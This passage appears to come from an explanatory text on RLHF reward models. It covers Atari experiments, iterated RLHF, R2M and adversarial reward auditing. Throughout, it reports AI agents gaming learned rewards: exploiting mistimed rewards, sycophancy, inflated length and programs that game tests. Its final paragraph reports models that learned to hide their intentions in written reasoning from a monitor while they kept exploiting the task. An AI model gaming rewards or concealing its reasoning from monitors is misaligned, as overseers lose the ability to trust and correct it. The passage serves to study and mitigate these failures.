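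The new agents had a fully trained reward from their first step, but they did not do significantly better than agents trained in the loop in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their return under the learned reward rose dramatically while their game score collapsed. Agents trained in the loop averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points in these games.

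The frozen rewards usually matched the game score closely over 1,000 steps of the old agent's play, but less closely over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues think agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if r̂ is high when an agent has nearly reached an object, the agent could approach it repeatedly without picking it up. When comparisons were collected during training, evaluators could mark such behaviour down once it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation. They did see the score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

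A program also made most of the comparisons in this study, but in separate runs contractors made them throughout training. The contractors' runs gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Contractors also mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, which was especially harmful in that game. Collecting new comparisons from the same people did not remove the preferences they shared.

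### Repeated rounds for language models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the loop with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The learned reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the KL penalty was very weak.

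In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if the policy had restarted from the reference policy each round. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

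Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. It also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which could explain part of the advantage. But fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset, since fitting r̂ to only the latest 1,000 also clearly beat the first round. Fitting it to 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest, but worse than pooling everything.

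Results also depended on which policy each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its responses less varied, so training on the new reward had a narrower range of responses to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards whatever the policy has learned.

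Combining the reward models from different rounds helped little at 70 million parameters, whether by averaging their scores or their parameters. At 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores gave results close to those of pooling by the fourth round. Pooling is simpler and needs only one reward model during policy training, but refitting that model takes more compute with every round.

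The labels in this experiment came from a model judge and were always correct by that judge's standard, so the experiment leaves out the kind of shared error that the Atari contractors made.

### Updating the reward without asking anyone

People can't compare responses after every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at each step without new comparisons. The paper describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies because they inflated its reward, and training collapsed.

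An ordinary reward model receives only the text of a response. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy network computes while processing the text. These can help distinguish responses that exploit a reward from normal ones. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal responses, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

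At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. R2M labels the one with the highest learned score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. It then updates a small part of the reward model on this pair, with an extra term in the loss that widens the differences between scores. The labels come from the reward model itself, so they can repeat its errors. If an apology gives a bad response the highest score, the update treats that response as the better one. Hidden states may show that apologetic responses are different, but not that they are worse.

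The results were nevertheless good:

| Win rate | Fixed reward model | Updated without hidden states | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, adjusted for length (Llama 3 8B) | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Reddit summaries (Pythia 2.8B) | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment, so training on its own labels didn't make it less accurate overall. But such labels can do harm. In the middle column, updating on them without hidden states made the summaries worse than leaving the reward unchanged, although the paper describes this variant as better than ordinary training. Language models judged the dialogue and the summaries. The final win rates don't show whether performance would have declined with longer training.

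### Searching for errors before training

Another way to find errors is to train a policy to exploit them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The "Hacker" is a language model that is rewarded for getting high scores from the reward model and for escaping detection. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability, p, that a response is genuinely good. Its good training examples are preferred responses from the original data, and its bad ones are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction.

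The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains the real policy on r̂ × p², or r̂ × p³ for programming. In a test on high-scoring responses, genuine ones had an average score of 0.91 and an average p of 0.89, while exploitative ones averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With p², responses with these values would receive rewards of 0.72 and 0.04. The multiplication works only if scores are positive, because a score of −2 with a p of 0.21 would become −0.09, which raises the exploit's reward. Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, so the developer first has to choose a constant that makes them positive.

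These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Before RL | Ordinary PPO | PPO after refitting r̂ to Hacker responses | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Refitting r̂ to the Hacker's responses removed much of the exploitation, and the Auditor removed more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the Auditor's continuous supervision, whereas a refitted reward is a one-time fix. But the Auditor is also frozen during this stage, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit either one. The advantage may instead come from the activations, which contain information that the final score discards.

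The study collected no new human judgements. GPT-4 decided which programs gamed the tests, while held-out tests checked directly whether programs worked. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised length bias fairly well, and one trained on length bias recognised sycophancy fairly well, but neither transferred well to programming. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss failures caused by defects in the preference data. If evaluators consistently prefer a flawed kind of answer, the Auditor may learn to treat it as genuine.

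### Which behaviour people should judge

Human comparisons are expensive relative to computation in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. They collected comparisons quickly at first and more slowly later, because the reward needs to be accurate from the beginning but some of the budget has to remain for behaviour that appears only late in training. For Atari, they also refitted the learned reward r̂ to only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old comparisons wouldn't outweigh new ones.

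Random samples of current behaviour cover what the policy does often but rarely include uncommon mistakes. Choosing pairs whose rewards are uncertain should give more information per comparison. In the earlier example, people had already compared response A 1,000 times, so ten more comparisons would hardly change its standard error. Ten more for response B would cut its standard error from 1.12 to about 0.65 if B kept winning 80% of the time.

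In practice, when Christiano's team picked the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, this worked worse in some tasks than picking at random. Ibarz's team found no improvement over random choice in Atari, and the extra models slowed down the updates. Disagreement between models is only a rough measure of uncertainty, and even real uncertainty may be about behaviour that no good policy would use. Christiano's team suggested choosing comparisons by how much the answer is expected to improve the result, but didn't test this.

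Having people judge the highest-scoring behaviour concentrates their effort on errors that training is about to exploit. This would have caught the tornado answer to the riddle about holes and water, but it can't reveal good behaviour that r̂ underrates. One compromise is to add the uncertainty to the score when choosing what to compare, and to subtract it when training the final policy. Adding two standard errors gives upper estimates of 3.63 for B and 1.14 for A, so people should compare B next even though a cautious policy would still use A.

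In their 2025 paper on imperfect reward models, Huang and colleagues use their result about the KL penalty to justify collecting comparisons from good policies. Their practical method chooses between candidate policies by how often each one's responses beat the current policy's, because win rates are easier to estimate than returns. The choice then depends on preferences rather than a learned score that may be too high.

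### When the reward and the policy chase each other

Refitting r̂ changes the policy, which changes the data for the next refit, and the process need not converge. In the earlier length example, a straight line fitted to short answers favours longer ones, while one fitted to long answers favours shorter ones. Each r̂ fits its own data well, but the policy can overshoot the best length of 300 tokens in every round.

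Pooling equal numbers of comparisons of short and long answers wouldn't help either, because the fitted line would be flat. Refitting after every small change in length would solve the problem, because the fitted line would slope upwards just below 300 tokens and downwards just above it.

Wolf and colleagues call a reward stable if refitting it to the behaviour it produces gives the same reward again. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to such a reward if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy.

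Stability wouldn't prove that the reward is right. If evaluators can't see a flaw, refitting may reproduce the same r̂ while the policy keeps the flaw. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that evaluators and policies can settle on shared blind spots. Their clearest example is a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and detected when it was exploiting a programming task. When developers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions and continued to exploit the task.
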